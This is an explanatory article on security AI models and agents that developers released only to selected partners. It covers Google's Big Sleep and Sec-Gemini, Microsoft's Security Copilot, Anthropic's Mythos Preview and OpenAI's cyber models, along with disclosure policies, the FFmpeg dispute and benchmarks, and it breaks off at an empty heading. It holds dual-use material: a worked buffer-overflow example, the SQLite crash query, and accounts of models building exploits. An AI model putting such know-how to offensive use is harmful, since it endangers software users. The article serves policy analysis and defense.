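# Security-specialized AI models and agents released only to selected partners

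## Security AI and the ways of limiting its release

Several AI developers build models and agents for computer security, mainly for finding and fixing flaws in software. Most AI products are open to anyone who signs up or pays, but many of these systems went first, or only, to organizations the developer had picked, such as software companies, security firms and foundations that support open-source code. Any such arrangement is called limited release. The practice goes back at least to 2023, when Google and Microsoft tested security assistants with invited customers, and Anthropic and OpenAI later adopted it. In 2025 developers limited release mainly to learn whether their tools worked, but in 2026 they did so mainly because they feared the tools worked well enough for attackers to misuse them.

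### From a memory bug to a patch

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use to do something the software's owner does not allow. A small invented case shows the principle. Imagine a photo viewer, in the programming language C, that displays the caption inside each picture file. The programmer has set aside 64 bytes of memory for it:

```
char caption[64];
int n = read_caption_length(file);
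copy_bytes(caption, file, n);
```

The second line reads the caption's length from the file, and the third copies that many bytes. No line checks that `n` is at most 64, so a 200-byte caption makes the viewer write 136 bytes past the end of the reserved space, overwriting whatever is next to it in memory. MITRE's *CWE-787*, an entry in a public list of software weaknesses, calls this an out-of-bounds write. The program may crash. In worse cases, an attacker can overwrite a return address, the stored location where the processor continues when a function ends, and make the computer run the attacker's code.

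A researcher reading the code would notice that whoever makes the picture also controls `n`. This might not be a real flaw, because an earlier part of the viewer may already reject long captions. To check, the researcher makes a picture with a 200-byte caption and opens it in a copy of the viewer built with Address Sanitizer, a tool that stops a program when it touches memory it should not. If the program runs normally, the suspected flaw is probably a false positive, meaning it is not a flaw after all. Researchers have long automated part of this search by fuzzing, feeding a program millions of random files and watching for crashes, but a fuzzer finds only the flaws that its files happen to trigger.

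The usual next step is coordinated disclosure, in which the researcher tells the software's maker privately and allows time for a fix before publishing. CERT/CC's *Phases of Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* divides the process into discovery, reporting, validation and prioritization, remediation, public awareness and deployment. For the photo viewer, the report goes to a maintainer, the often unpaid person who looks after an open-source project. The maintainer repeats the test and decides how urgent the flaw is compared with others in the queue, which is called triage. The patch may be one line that rejects captions over 64 bytes, but the maintainer still has to check that ordinary pictures open. Until the report arrived, the flaw was a zero-day, a vulnerability unknown to the software's makers. After the fix, it usually gets a CVE number, an entry in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities.

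Publishing a security fix shows attackers where to look, and users are safe only once they have installed it. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) covers research in which Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, turned newly disclosed vulnerabilities into exploits (working methods or programs that make use of a vulnerability) in hours instead of weeks. At that speed, installation delays that were once tolerable become dangerous.

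The test picture that proves the flaw to the maintainer is also the beginning of an exploit. The maintainer and the attacker both need to know which input reaches the faulty line and what the extra bytes overwrite. The attacker then has more work of the same kind, choosing those 136 bytes so that the processor jumps somewhere useful and getting past defenses such as the random placement of programs in memory. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for such skills, which came with general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The same gains made the model better at both patching and exploiting flaws.

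A model can become good at finding vulnerabilities before it becomes good at exploiting them. Anthropic reported 112 of the bugs that its earlier Opus 4.6 model found in the Firefox browser, and all 112 were real. But the same model turned flaws in Firefox's JavaScript engine into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. A developer may therefore have, for a while, a model that helps defenders much more than attackers. Tools that serve both are usually called dual-use.

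### Data, training and tools

People use "security model" for three different things. The simplest is a general model that looks up current security data when it receives a question. CyberScoop's *Google hopes its experimental AI model can unearth new security use cases* describes Google's Sec-Gemini in similar terms. Its answers draw partly on intelligence about attackers from Mandiant, a security firm that Google owns, and on a database of open-source vulnerabilities. Such a system can take account of a CVE entry that changed a few days ago. Sec-Gemini doesn't fit this category neatly, since Google also told CyberScoop that it kept training the model on this kind of data.

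Fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen examples. It can add knowledge or skill and change which requests the model refuses. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) introduces GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model with both changes. It refuses legitimate security work less often than the ordinary GPT-5.4, and it can examine compiled programs for flaws without their source code.

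An agent is a model that acts in steps, using tools such as a code browser, a debugger or a test runner. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, instructions and workflow. Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness: they put the program and its source code in a container, an isolated computing environment, with no internet connection, and prompted the model with about a paragraph of text to find a vulnerability. The model read code, identified possible flaws, ran the program to test for them, and repeated this as often as necessary. It then reported either no bug or a bug with a proof-of-concept exploit and the steps to reproduce it.

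The harness gives each copy of the model a different file so that the copies don't find the same bug hundreds of times. The model first rates the files from 1 to 5, and the search starts with the highest-rated ones. A file that only defines constants gets a 1, and one that processes raw data from the internet might get a 5. A final copy then judges whether the bug in each report is real and interesting, which filters out bugs that would affect almost no one. Human specialists check the most severe findings before anyone reports them to the maintainers.

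These differences affect how much a limited release can hold back. If a developer withholds an agent but sells the underlying model, outsiders can build their own harness. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, notes that fine-tuning and added tools can raise a model's abilities for a fraction of its development cost. It cites researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic whose harness let models carry out complex attack sequences they had previously failed to complete. Carlini and colleagues' harness, by contrast, is so simple that most of the ability must lie in the model, so restricting access to the model holds back much more in that case.

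### Four forms of limited release

In the most closed arrangement, the developer keeps the system to itself and shares only the findings. Google did this with Big Sleep, an agent that its vulnerability research team, Google Project Zero (2024), built with Google DeepMind. In *A summer of security*, Google promises to report what the agent finds through the normal disclosure process and points to a public list of disclosed flaws. Outsiders can check the flaws on that list but can't tell from it how often the agent missed something or raised a false alarm.

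In a private beta, invited users test an unfinished product and can see some of those failures for themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI invited "select partners" to use Aardvark, an agent that looks for flaws in a team's source code, and help refine its detection accuracy, validation of findings and reports.

A developer may instead release a model only to vetted organizations. Anthropic did this with Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered to a limited group of industry partners and open-source developers under the name Project Glasswing. The aim was to give selected defenders the capability before others had it.

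A developer can also release a model publicly and restrict only some of its uses. The public version has cyber safeguards, or guardrails, which are training and filters that make the model refuse or block risky security requests. Vetted organizations get a version with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber program works this way, with identity checks and several access tiers. GPT-5.4-Cyber, which is reserved for the highest tier, only partly fits this approach because its fine-tuning added skills as well as removing refusals.

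*Asymmetry by Design*, which appeared before most of these releases, proposed that developers restrict AI systems according to their capability. They would release weak systems widely and actively promote them to defenders, offer stronger ones under managed access, and limit the most dangerous to a select few. In one three-tier example, major operating-system makers get a model with minimal safeguards, smaller security firms and researchers can use a model to develop a proof-of-concept exploit but not to plan an attack on a named target, and everyone else gets the ordinary version. The proposal treats access for defenders as a goal in itself, even at the most restrictive level. If defenders go without a system while a hostile state builds or steals an equivalent, the restriction leaves them worse prepared.

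### Telling the reasons apart

A developer might limit a release because it does not yet trust the product, cannot serve more users, fears misuse, or benefits commercially from exclusivity. Its announcements may not give the real reason, since the company has an interest in sounding careful or in making its model sound formidable. The terms of access, and what eventually ends the limit, are harder to misrepresent.

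| Possible reason | Terms that would fit | What should end the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Unproven quality | Duties to test and give feedback; varied testers | Better accuracy and fewer false positives |
| Cost and capacity | Quotas and waiting lists, with little interest in who applies | More computing power or cheaper runs |
| Misuse | Identity checks and monitoring; tests that show skill at exploitation | Effective safeguards, patched software, or equally able models elsewhere |
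| Commercial advantage | Places for existing or prospective customers | A sales launch or a rival's product |

Sec-Gemini is a fairly clear case of unproven quality. Google expected to admit dozens of organizations. When asked whether the assistant would be useful during a live attack, its research lead Bursztein told CyberScoop, "We just don't know until we try it." Aardvark's terms are more mixed. OpenAI's *Aardvark Private Beta Interest Form* required testers to use the product and give qualitative feedback, which also suggests doubts about quality. OpenAI warned that it could not accommodate everyone, but did not say what was in short supply. It may have been computing power, or just staff to work with the testers.

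The misuse argument for limiting release is stronger when a developer has measured the danger. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, call Mythos Preview's skill at building exploits one of Anthropic's primary motivations for avoiding a general release. They were most worried that the model could carry an attack through from a flaw to a complete chain of exploits. Sceptics, whose case Epoch AI examined, thought that Anthropic was exaggerating. They pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that its launch caused no catastrophe. The comparison is sensible but inconclusive, because safeguards on GPT-5.5 could explain why no catastrophe followed, and a benchmark that tests finding flaws may be a poor measure of the ability to exploit them.

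Under its terms for more permissive models, OpenAI may restrict customers whose use of a model it cannot see, such as those for whom it retains no data. This would not relieve a shortage of computing power, but it makes sense if OpenAI is worried about what customers might do. A company can also have several reasons for limiting release. While Aardvark was in private beta, OpenAI was already working out which security capabilities to offer broadly and which to restrict by tier.

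Ee and Kraprayoon (2026), in *Beyond Glasswing*, defend managed access as a way to gain time, because finding flaws has sped up more than fixing them and developers need to test patches before distributing them. But they concede that managed access reduces transparency, which makes it harder for outsiders to verify a developer's claims about a model, and that it divides organizations into those with access and those without.

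### Sec-PaLM and Security Copilot

The 2023 precursors were assistants that mainly explained alerts, suspicious code and intelligence about attackers to security staff. Neither company presented its product as an agent that searches for zero-day vulnerabilities.

*Supercharging security with generative AI* (Potti, 2023) announced Sec-PaLM, a language model that Google had fine-tuned for security, on April 24, 2023. The model drew on Google's visibility into online threats and Mandiant's knowledge of vulnerabilities, malware and attackers. It powered the Security AI Workbench platform, whose first partner was the consulting firm Accenture. A feature that explained what potentially malicious scripts do was available in preview immediately. Other products were to go to "trusted testers" in the following months and to a broader preview that summer. Potti gave no reason for releasing them in stages.

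Microsoft (2023) had announced Security Copilot four weeks earlier, on March 28. It combined OpenAI's GPT-4 with a security-specific model and Microsoft's own threat data. The company admitted that the product made mistakes and built in a way for users to report them. At first, only customers in a private preview could use it. In July 2023 Microsoft promised a larger Early Access Program for the fall, with priority for Defender for Endpoint customers "to help us focus our learning". This technical reason is plausible, since it is easier to learn from testers who use the same underlying product. Giving these customers priority also rewarded them for buying Microsoft's software, and the company encouraged its sales partners to prepare customers for Copilot by installing Defender.

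Mukherjee (2023) confirms in *Security Copilot with Microsoft Intune* that the program opened on October 19. "Qualified customers" could ask their Microsoft sales representative about joining. According to a copy of Microsoft's FAQ on another website, the program was an "invite-only paid preview" at a single fixed price, with no refunds after seven days. Customers also needed a non-disclosure agreement to join its online community. The fee and the involvement of sales staff suggest a commercial motive alongside the need for feedback, and Microsoft's announcements did not cite misuse as a reason for limiting access.

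In a Microsoft survey in October 2023, preview customers reported saving up to 40 percent of the time they spent on core tasks, but that is the best case. A later controlled study, also by Microsoft, is more informative. It found that experienced analysts worked 22 percent faster with the product and were 7 percent more accurate. Microsoft put the product on sale worldwide on April 1, 2024, with pay-as-you-go pricing, about a year after the private preview began.

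## Big Sleep, 2024 to 2025: an agent Google kept in-house

Google announced its Big Sleep agent in November 2024. Unlike Sec-PaLM and Security Copilot, it searched source code for unknown vulnerabilities and ran tests to confirm them.

### Naptime

The agent grew out of Naptime, a framework Project Zero had been working on since mid-2023. Two members of the team described it in June 2024 (Glazunov and Brand, 2024). The name was a joke about researchers napping while the software did their jobs.

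Glazunov and Brand began by criticizing how others tested models. In CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests from Meta, a model received the source file of a small C++ program and had to produce a single string that would crash it. The model could not write out its reasoning, run the program or try again. Human researchers form an idea, test it and correct it, so Glazunov and Brand let models do the same.

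Naptime gives the model four tools. A code browser looks up a function or variable and finds where it is used. A Python interpreter does exact arithmetic and builds complicated inputs. A debugger runs the target program, pauses it at chosen lines and shows the values in memory. Naptime compiles the target with Address Sanitizer, so memory errors cause a visible crash. The model uses the fourth tool, a reporter, to declare success or give up. If it declares success, a separate controller checks whether the target crashed, so a plausible but wrong explanation does not count.

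The researchers had hoped that a model would consider several hypotheses in one attempt, but this turned out to be very inefficient. They ran up to 20 independent attempts instead, each of up to 16 steps, and counted the best result. A perfect score on a test was 1. These were the average scores of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo:

| Test | Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
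|---|---|---|---|
| Buffer overflow | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Advanced memory corruption (corrected) | 0.32 | 0.32 | 0.55 |

The extra attempts explain little of the gain on the buffer overflow tests, whose flaws resemble the one in the photo viewer. One attempt with Naptime scored higher than 20 attempts without it. The gain on the other tests was smaller. Glazunov and Brand first reported a score of 0.76 on those tests, but then noticed that some of the programs had an easy crash that Meta had not intended. The table gives the scores after they removed that crash.

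The researchers did not think the framework was ready to change a security researcher's daily work. Every test program contained a flaw that the model could reach by typing input on the command line. In a large real program, much of the work is finding where to look and understanding what an attacker can control.

### The SQLite flaw

Big Sleep's developers made the search easier by starting from previously fixed flaws, a method called variant analysis. Programmers often make the same mistake in several places, and a patch may repair only one of them. Project Zero kept seeing attackers exploit variants of patched flaws, so it knew fuzzing was missing some of these variants. A past flaw also gives a model a specific idea to test, which suits it better than an open-ended search.

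For their first large trial on real software, the developers chose SQLite, an open-source database engine that many other programs contain. They collected recent changes to its code and removed trivial ones by hand. They then gave the agent a change along with its author's description, and asked it to look for related problems in the current version. Google Project Zero published excerpts from a successful run with the Gemini 1.5 Pro model:

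1. The agent read a large change to the way SQLite handles search conditions. It formed the hypothesis that some related code handled them incorrectly.
2. It adapted a test that came with the change and ran it in the debugger. The test failed because this copy of SQLite lacked an extension that it needed.
3. The agent searched the code for a built-in substitute and chose `generate_series`, which produces a table of numbers.
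4. It wrote a query using `generate_series`, and SQLite crashed.
5. It worked out the cause from the crash and wrote a report with a one-line query that reproduced it.

The query was `SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;`. SQLite numbers columns from 0 upward but uses -1 for the row identifier, ROWID. The faulty function subtracts 1 from the column number and uses the result as a position in a short array. For ROWID that position is -2, which is before the array begins, so the function overwrites part of a memory address stored nearby. It uses the damaged address on its next pass through the loop, which an attacker could probably exploit. The agent's copy of SQLite had debugging checks that stopped the program just before the overwrite, but release builds leave those checks out.

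The flaw was only loosely related to the change the agent started from, and the agent's first hypothesis was vague. The developers did not consider this a failing, because human researchers often find one bug while studying another. The developers reported the flaw in early October 2024, and SQLite's maintainers fixed it the same day. The faulty code was not yet in an official release, so users were never at risk.

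Years of fuzzing had missed the flaw in SQLite, partly because of how the fuzzers were set up. OSS-Fuzz, Google's fuzzing service for open-source projects, tested a copy without `generate_series`. Another fuzzing program contained an older version of the function, which did not have the flaw. To see whether a better setup would have been enough, the developers ran AFL, a widely used fuzzer, on the same program they had given the agent, with sample inputs that contained both `generate_series` and `rowid`. After 150 hours of processor time, AFL had not found the flaw. AFL measures progress by how much of the code its inputs reach, and a query can reach the faulty line without triggering the flaw.

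AFL was a weak baseline, however, because most random changes to a database query produce nonsense that SQLite rejects immediately. The developers admitted this and thought a fuzzer designed for the particular program would probably find flaws at least as well as their agent. They called their results "highly experimental".

### CVE-2025-6965 and the first 20 reports

On July 15, 2025, Google said Big Sleep had found another SQLite flaw, CVE-2025-6965, known only to attackers, who were about to use it. Google believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly stopped an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

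According to The Record's *Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*, Google's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not identify the vulnerability. The group passed these clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to find it. Joyce (2025), who ran the group, adds in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing the agent's job would have had to compare two versions of the source code by hand. This suggests that the agent again had a code change to start from, as in 2024.

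Outsiders can verify the flaw. SecurityWeek explains that a query could contain more aggregate terms, such as sums and counts, than there were columns available, which corrupted memory. SQLite's maintainers fixed it in version 3.50.2 in late June. But Google would not tell The Record who the attackers were or what traces they had left, so Google is the only source for the claim that they were about to exploit the flaw. Google also called the flaw critical, but Techzine's *Google’s AI Big Sleep discovers twenty new security vulnerabilities in open source* gives it a severity score of 7.2 out of 10, which is high on the standard scale, where critical starts at 9.

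On August 4, 2025, Google vice president Heather Adkins said that the company had reported the first 20 vulnerabilities discovered with Big Sleep. They affected widely used open-source software, including the image processor ImageMagick and the video toolkit FFmpeg. Google withheld the details to give the projects time to fix the flaws. According to Çelebi (2025), in *Google unveils Big Sleep AI for vulnerability detection*, the agent found and reproduced the flaws without help, and a person checked them before Google reported them.

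Google did not say how many of the agent's suggestions its staff rejected to arrive at 20 reports, or how much computing and staff time those reports took. The 2024 post says the developers measured progress on small programs with known flaws, which would have shown them how often the agent missed one, but it gives no scores. *Stronger with every update* (2026), by Google's Chrome security team, says that a newer harness produced fewer false positives, but does not give a rate.

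Google has described only its own teams using Big Sleep, and its posts about the agent from 2024, 2025 and 2026 mention no way to apply for access. Besides Project Zero and the threat intelligence group, the Chrome team used it in 2025 to find flaws in the browser's JavaScript engine and graphics code. By July 2026, Google was running it every day on new changes to Chrome, together with a patching agent called CodeMender. In May 2026, the two tools stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities from reaching users. Outsiders benefited from the work in other ways, for example when Google used the Big Sleep team's test set for Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a 2026 security model.

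Those posts also don't explain why Google kept the agent in-house. A likely reason in 2024 is that Google saw Big Sleep as a research project that wasn't ready for others. Fear of misuse is an unlikely reason for that year, because Project Zero had published Naptime's design and excerpts from Big Sleep's work, and said it wanted to keep the gap between public and private research as small as possible. Naptime also worked with models anyone could use, so a skilled outside team could have built something similar. The research-project explanation is weaker for 2025, when Google said the agent had exceeded its expectations. By then it may have been easier to have experts run the agent and check its reports than to turn it into a product.

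### Announcing reports within a week

Google's disclosure rules mattered more because it shared Big Sleep's findings instead of the agent. Under Project Zero's standard policy, a software maker has 90 days to fix a flaw. If a fix comes out in time, Project Zero publishes its report 30 days later, so that users have time to install it. If not, it publishes when the 90 days are up.

On July 29, 2025, Project Zero added an earlier step on a trial basis, which it called Reporting Transparency. Within about a week of reporting a flaw, the team would publicly name the company or project that had received the report, the affected product, the date of the report and the deadline (Willis, 2025). It would not release technical details or anything else it thought would help attackers find the flaw. Big Sleep's reports would follow the same policy.

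The aim was to shorten what Willis calls the "upstream patch gap". A company that makes graphics chips may fix a flaw in its driver, but phone owners remain exposed until phone makers add the fix to their own updates. A phone maker that sees the early notice knows that a fix is coming and can ask about it.

Willis expected the notices to bring unwelcome attention to some developers who gain nothing from an early warning because nobody else builds on their software, but he thought a simple policy for everyone was worth it. The commenter woodruffw raised a more serious problem in an online discussion, *Policy and Disclosure* (2025). A small, stable project may make fewer than ten changes in 90 days that could relate to security. Anyone who knows that a fix is due can watch for it, identify the flaw from it, and start writing an exploit before most users have updated.

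In November 2026, Google Project Zero was still updating its public list of reports, which is separate from Big Sleep's. For most of the 2026 flaws that makers have fixed, it gives the date when the first user's device received the fix as "Unknown", so the list shows little about the delay that the policy was supposed to shorten. It shows more about how quickly makers respond. The FreeType font project fixed four flaws within four days each. Six reports had passed the deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android system and Pixel phones.

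### The FFmpeg dispute

FFmpeg converts and plays audio and video. Chrome, Firefox, YouTube and the VLC player all use it, but volunteers write nearly all of its code. Google had been finding flaws in it long before Big Sleep. Google (2014) described how two of its researchers had searched the project for flaws, an effort they summed up as "FFmpeg and a thousand fixes", and thanked FFmpeg's developers for their hard work on the fixes.

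FFmpeg received bug reports from Big Sleep in August and September 2025. Google rated most of them as low or medium severity, according to PiunikaWeb (2025). One flaw was in the code for LucasArts Smush, a video format used in 1990s computer games. FFmpeg's maintainers fixed it, and on October 30 they posted on X that the patch concerned the first 10 to 20 frames of *Rebel Assault II*, a game from 1995. They called the finding "CVE slop" (Rudra, 2025, *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"*).

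The maintainers did not say that the flaw was imaginary, though "slop" usually means worthless AI output. They thought it unfair for trillion-dollar companies to run AI on "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix whatever it found. They wanted Google to send patches with its reports or pay for the work. On November 11, Slashdot's *FFmpeg To Google* (2025) repeated a headline from The New Stack that summarized the demand as "Fund Us or Stop Sending Bugs."

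The deadline made the request hard to ignore. Volunteers can normally leave a bug in an old game format unfixed for years, but here Google would publish the details if they did. Rudra's article treats the 90-day limit as part of the new policy, though the limit was much older. The 2025 change let people see within a week that FFmpeg had an unfixed flaw.

Other maintainers had similar complaints. Nick Wellnhofer maintained libxml2, a library that all major browsers use, and spent unpaid hours checking security reports from outsiders. According to PiunikaWeb, he complained that Google could afford the best security researchers and had them "breathing down the necks of volunteers". He gave up a related library, libxslt, and said he would stop maintaining libxml2 in December 2025.

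In *FFmpeg thanks Google for the bug reporting*, Jacobs reports that Google argued its disclosure policy leads to faster fixes and more accountability. That is a defense of deadlines and early notices, but it does not explain why a company with Google's resources sent a report without a patch. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard, a software security company, also defended disclosure, saying that publishing information about vulnerabilities is a public good even if it temporarily makes more work for maintainers.

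Security researchers also argued that FFmpeg is so widely used that its developers have a responsibility to fix flaws, even if they are volunteers. They said that Google did not create the flaws, and that attackers with similar AI tools would soon have found them anyway. Some of Slashdot's readers added that the age of the game, *Rebel Assault II*, was irrelevant because an attacker can make a new file in the old format and upload it to a website that uses FFmpeg to process videos. If the site's operators know about the flaw, they can at least turn that format off. Another reader replied that FFmpeg leaves the format out unless someone chooses to include it, but others pointed out that many ready-made copies include all the optional parts.

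The researchers were right that an obscure format can be dangerous, and FFmpeg's maintainers evidently thought the flaw was worth fixing. But that doesn't settle who should pay for the fix. Google makes money from products that contain FFmpeg and had already spent money on finding the flaw. It could also have had an engineer write the patch. That would have saved the volunteers some work, though they must still review any patch they accept. One of Jacobs's readers thought reviewing patches takes as long as writing them.

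Google was already working on automated patches when FFmpeg posted about the game. More than three weeks earlier, on October 6, *How we're securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025) had presented CodeMender as a way to handle more flaws than people could fix. Later, by July 2026, Google and other donors had given $12.5 million to Alpha-Omega, which helps open-source maintainers respond to vulnerability reports. Google also helped found Akrites, which collects such reports in one place and has its own response team to reduce the work for each project.

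By then the volume of reports had grown well beyond what Google alone was sending. The maintainers of QEMU, an open-source program that imitates computer hardware, saw reports rise sharply from about March 2026. One person filed 120 seemingly valid reports within minutes, according to *Bugpocalypse, or reporting bugs in an AI age* (Bennée, 2026). Another report ran to nearly 4,000 words, and Bennée still could not tell whether the flaw was serious. In October 2026 Google also paused rewards in the bug bounty program for its own open-source software because its staff could not keep up with the automated reports (TechSpot, *Google pauses bug bounties for open source*, 2026).

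## Sec-Gemini, April 2025: an assistant for dozens of organizations

Google kept Big Sleep to itself but let outsiders try another security system, Sec-Gemini v1. Bursztein and Tishchenko (2025) presented it on April 4, 2025, in *Google announces Sec-Gemini v1, a new experimental cybersecurity model*. It was an assistant, closer to Security Copilot than to Big Sleep. Security staff could ask it how a break-in had happened, who might be behind it, or how much harm a known vulnerability could do, but Google did not present it as a tool for finding unknown vulnerabilities.

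### Salt Typhoon and live data

A language model's training data stops at a fixed date, so it includes nothing about a hacking group that investigators named last week. Google therefore connected its general model, Gemini, to Mandiant's reports, the open-source vulnerability database OSV, and Google Threat Intelligence, its service for tracking attackers.

In Google's example, a user asked Sec-Gemini about Salt Typhoon, a group that US officials have linked to the Chinese government. Sec-Gemini identified it as a threat actor, the security industry's term for a person or group behind attacks, and described it at length using Mandiant's data. According to Google, some other models did not recognize the name. The user then asked about the vulnerabilities mentioned in that description. Sec-Gemini gave technical details from OSV and used Mandiant's data to relate the vulnerabilities to the attackers.

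The second answer is probably more useful. A telephone company may have hundreds of unfixed flaws, and their severity scores don't show which ones attackers are using against similar companies. If one of the flaws appears in a report on a group that breaks into telephone companies, the staff should probably fix that one first. Analysts could already work this out by searching each source themselves, but Casey Ellis of Bugcrowd, which organizes rewards for finding flaws, told CyberScoop that combining the sources could save them much of the time this takes.

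Google chose the example, so it shows what the assistant could do but not how reliably it could do it. A model with current data can still misread a report or link a flaw to the wrong group. Bursztein said Google selected its training data very carefully to reduce invented facts and citations, but there was "no one magic trick" for preventing them.

### CTI-MCQ and CTI-RCM

Google also reported results from two tests in a set that Alam, Bhusal and colleagues (2024), at the Rochester Institute of Technology, introduced in *CTIBench*. CTI stands for cyber threat intelligence, which is information about attackers and their methods.

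CTI-MCQ has 2,500 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Alam and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write questions and answers from web pages. People then checked about 3,000 of the questions, removed any that had several correct options or whose answer was not on the page, and corrected GPT-4o's wrong answers. Well over half of the final questions came from MITRE's public material on attackers and their techniques, and another 750 came from its list of software weaknesses.

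In CTI-RCM, short for root cause mapping, a model reads the description of a vulnerability and names the type of mistake behind it. For the photo viewer with the 64-byte caption, the right answer would be CWE-787, an out-of-bounds write. MITRE's list of these types had more than 900 entries in 2024, and descriptions often include distracting details. Alam and colleagues give the example of CVE-2018-15506, a flaw in the media program BubbleUPnP. Its description mentions an "XML External Entity Processing (XXE) attack", in which a malicious file makes a program fetch other files. It then explains at length that an attacker could read private files, crack a password or run commands on other computers, none of which matters for this test. Searching MITRE's list for "XXE" leads to the correct type, CWE-611.

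The test consists of 1,000 such descriptions from 2024, which Alam and colleagues drew at random from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. GPT-4 did best of the five models they tried, getting 71 percent of answers right on CTI-MCQ and 72 percent on CTI-RCM. Gemini 1.5 scored about 65 and 67 percent.

Google said that Sec-Gemini beat other models, including ones from OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Mistral AI, by at least 11% on CTI-MCQ and at least 10.5% on CTI-RCM. Bursztein and Tishchenko attributed the lead to Google Threat Intelligence, OSV and other data sources, but did not say whether the other models could look anything up. If those models had to answer from memory, the comparison partly measured access to data. The lead could still matter to a customer who wants correct answers, whatever their source, but it would not show that Google had the better model or that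 a rival with the same data would do worse.

It is also unclear why intelligence about attackers would help so much on these tests. Most of the multiple-choice questions came from public pages that every developer could have used for training. The answers to CTI-RCM are also public, in the same database as the descriptions. Google did not say whether Sec-Gemini could look up those entries during the test. An analyst could sensibly do so in daily work, but in a test of understanding it would amount to copying the answer.

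Sec-Gemini v1 soon lost its lead on CTI-RCM. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025), published that October, used Google's test procedure to evaluate a family of small models called CyberPal 2.0. The version with 20 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, scored higher than Sec-Gemini v1, and even the 4-billion-parameter version beat the other leading models in the comparison. The CyberPal models presumably had no access to Google's private intelligence, so a high score on this test is weak evidence of what that intelligence adds.

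*CTIConnect* (2025) made a fairer comparison by giving ten models the same three ways of retrieving threat data. OpenAI's GPT-5 did best overall, but the freely downloadable Qwen-3-235B equalled or beat all the proprietary models at matching different references to the same thing and at drawing conclusions from several documents. Sec-Gemini's advantage might therefore have been smaller, at least on some tasks, if its rivals had used the same data.

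Neither of Google's tests resembles a real incident, where responders aren't given four options or a tidy description of the flaw. They may start with one strange login and have to decide which records to examine. They also have to act before they are sure, and a wrong guess can mean shutting down a healthy server while the attacker continues elsewhere. *Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (2026), a study of AI for police who respond to cyberattacks, makes a similar criticism of a related test in which models recommend countermeasures. GPT models wrote most of that test's attack scenarios, which contain so much technical detail that they poorly match what a first responder faces.

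*CTI-REALM* (Chakraborty, Ho and colleagues, 2026) describes a more realistic test from Microsoft. An agent reads a report about an attack, searches records from simulated attacks on Linux and cloud systems, and writes a rule to detect the attack. GPT-5 scored about 0.57 and the older GPT-4.1 about 0.42. These scores aren't comparable with the percentages on Google's tests, but they suggest that even strong models had trouble when they had to find the evidence themselves. But researchers kept using the older tests, and both appear in *MiST*, a September 2026 paper on training models for security.

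### Free access for research

Google offered Sec-Gemini free to selected "organizations, institutions, professionals, and NGOs" for research. Anyone interested had to fill in an online form. Tishchenko, the product manager, told CyberScoop that the work would be non-commercial and that Google would work with academic and non-governmental organizations. Testers were still supposed to try the assistant in their own security work. Microsoft had charged for its invite-only preview of Security Copilot in 2023.

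Google wanted people to find new uses for the free assistant, but it planned to start with a small group of testers. Bursztein explained that Google did not know how the testers would use it, whether it would work for them, or whether it had "failure cases". Google planned to learn from them, improve the model for the uses they found, and share the lessons.

This explanation fits the terms, since a small group is enough to reveal common failures and Google's staff can talk to each member. The testers were non-commercial, so the test is unlikely to have been mainly a way to find paying customers. Google may still have had a commercial reason to limit access, because it sells its threat intelligence and a free assistant open to everyone could have given away part of a paid product.

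Google did not mention misuse as a reason for limiting access. The danger was probably smaller than with a model that writes exploits, since Sec-Gemini mostly explained attacks that investigators already knew about. An attacker could still have used it to learn, for example, how much Mandiant knew about the attacker's own group. Google may have considered that risk when it chose testers, but its statements about the assistant don't suggest that it was a major concern.

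Ellis approved of letting security professionals try the assistant early, because Google would get feedback and could earn their trust. But he worried that some employers might use such tools to replace security staff, and said the real value came from combining the model with people's expertise.

### Players at DEF CON

Google has not published a list of the selected testers, and none of them appears to have published a detailed account of using Sec-Gemini. The closest public evidence of their opinions is a survey from an August 2025 contest, whose players were not necessarily part of the original group.

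Google and the aircraft maker Airbus held the contest at DEF CON 33, a large hacker conference in Las Vegas. In this capture-the-flag event, players solved security puzzles to find hidden pieces of text. They could ask Sec-Gemini or one of several well-known general models for help. Nearly 500 people completed the introductory puzzles, and 23 percent of participants had never used AI for security before. *Accelerating adoption of AI for cybersecurity at DEF CON 33* (Bursztein and Tishchenko, 2025) reports that 77 percent of respondents found Sec-Gemini "very helpful" or "extremely helpful" for the puzzles.

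The result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence about security work. Google did not say how many people answered the question, and players who disliked the assistant may have switched to another one and skipped the question. A puzzle also has a known solution, and a player who follows bad advice loses only a few minutes. Google did not publish ratings for the other models, which would have been the most useful figure because players had those models in the same window. Google said it was already using lessons from the contest in the "next iteration" of Sec-Gemini and promised to publish more of what it had learned.

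*How Google Does It* (Chuvakin and Swierad, 2025) describes better ways to judge such a tool. Swierad led product strategy for Sec-Gemini, though the article is about Google's internal security agents in general. Google checks whether those agents find threats that staff had missed and how much repetitive work they remove. It also counts the ideas for new uses that staff send in, as a sign of trust. Comparable figures from Sec-Gemini's outside testers would be much better evidence of its value than a multiple-choice score, but Google has not released any.

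### Searching logs with Timesketch

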